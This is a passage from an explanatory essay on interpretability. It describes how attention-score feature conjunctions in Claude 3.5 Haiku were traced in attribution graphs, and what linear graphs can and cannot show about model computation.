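The gap left by frozen attention is easier to fill, because an attention score is exactly a sum of products, each multiplying a feature at the current position by a feature at an earlier one. Ge and colleagues used this to explain why GPT-2 small completes the second "Web" in a sentence about "WebM" with "M". A feature for "Web" at the current token matched a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier "M".

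Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, built these products into attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each edge between positions, their method identifies the attention heads that carry it and measures how much each pair of features, acting as a conjunction, raises or lowers each head's attention score.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", Haiku predicted typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of match contributed separately to the attention score. "Mary" matched "the token after Mary", and a feature for aunts' names matched the same feature at the earlier position.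 The mixed pairs contributed little, so the score was a sum of two specific conjunctions.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to features that mark the correct answer. They attend to correct answers somewhat on any prompt, and more strongly when the context requires a choice. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's answer. The method also confirmed an earlier guess about how Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is". Features for "opposite" at the current position help direct certain heads' attention to "small", and those heads turn it into "large". Haiku predicted synonyms of "small" when the "opposite" features were suppressed.

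When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of attention heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and another group does so if it doesn't. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the first group's score and lowers the second's, while pairing it with "red" does the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The team had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

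No additive account could replace this conjunction, for the same reason as in the example of births and deaths in Vienna and Salzburg. A banana is yellow and a strawberry is red, but swapping the colours makes both statements false. The ordinary edges helped little here because they led back to similar features at "banana" in both versions of the question. Only the heads that carried them clearly differed.

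With this repair, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, because Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to keep track of individual heads. The products explain the attention scores, but not how positions compete in the softmax. In the multiple-choice example, error terms hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct. We also can't infer from these examples how often attention matters this much, since the team chose several of them because the earlier graphs had failed there.

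### Which uses of a linear graph survive

How common conjunctions are matters least when a linear account is used to list the features that take part in a computation. Both inputs of an AND have positive edges, so both appear in the list. Two inputs that could each activate a feature alone also appear, although removing them one at a time might suggest that neither matters. The list will still omit features whose only role is to direct attention or keep another feature inactive.

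Ranking the features works if conjunctions are a minority. In the high-threshold example, the order of A and B is meaningless because the feature needs both, but a few such cases won't ruin a ranking of hundreds of features. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that rankings are reasonably reliable in practice, as long as attention stays fixed.

Predicting the effects of interventions is harder because each feature on a path can switch off. Suppose a path runs through four features, each independently conjunctive with the same probability. If 5 percent of features are conjunctive, the path has an 81 percent chance of containing none. At 30 percent, that chance falls to 24 percent. Even if MLP conjunctions are common, checking the thresholds would help with them on short paths. Over many layers, the errors that Ameisen and colleagues measured make precise predictions unreliable, whatever the share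 of conjunctions.

A graph that leaves out even one important conjunction is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 for their best transcoder of the research model. The score measures how much of the input to important features comes from other features or tokens rather than error terms. It takes the attention patterns as given, so the "Sally" graph could score a perfect 1 without explaining why the model attended to "Sally". Removing a circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears isn't enough to show completeness either. Chen and colleagues prove that a circuit can pass that test with only one input from each AND, so it could be missing the other half of every conjunction.
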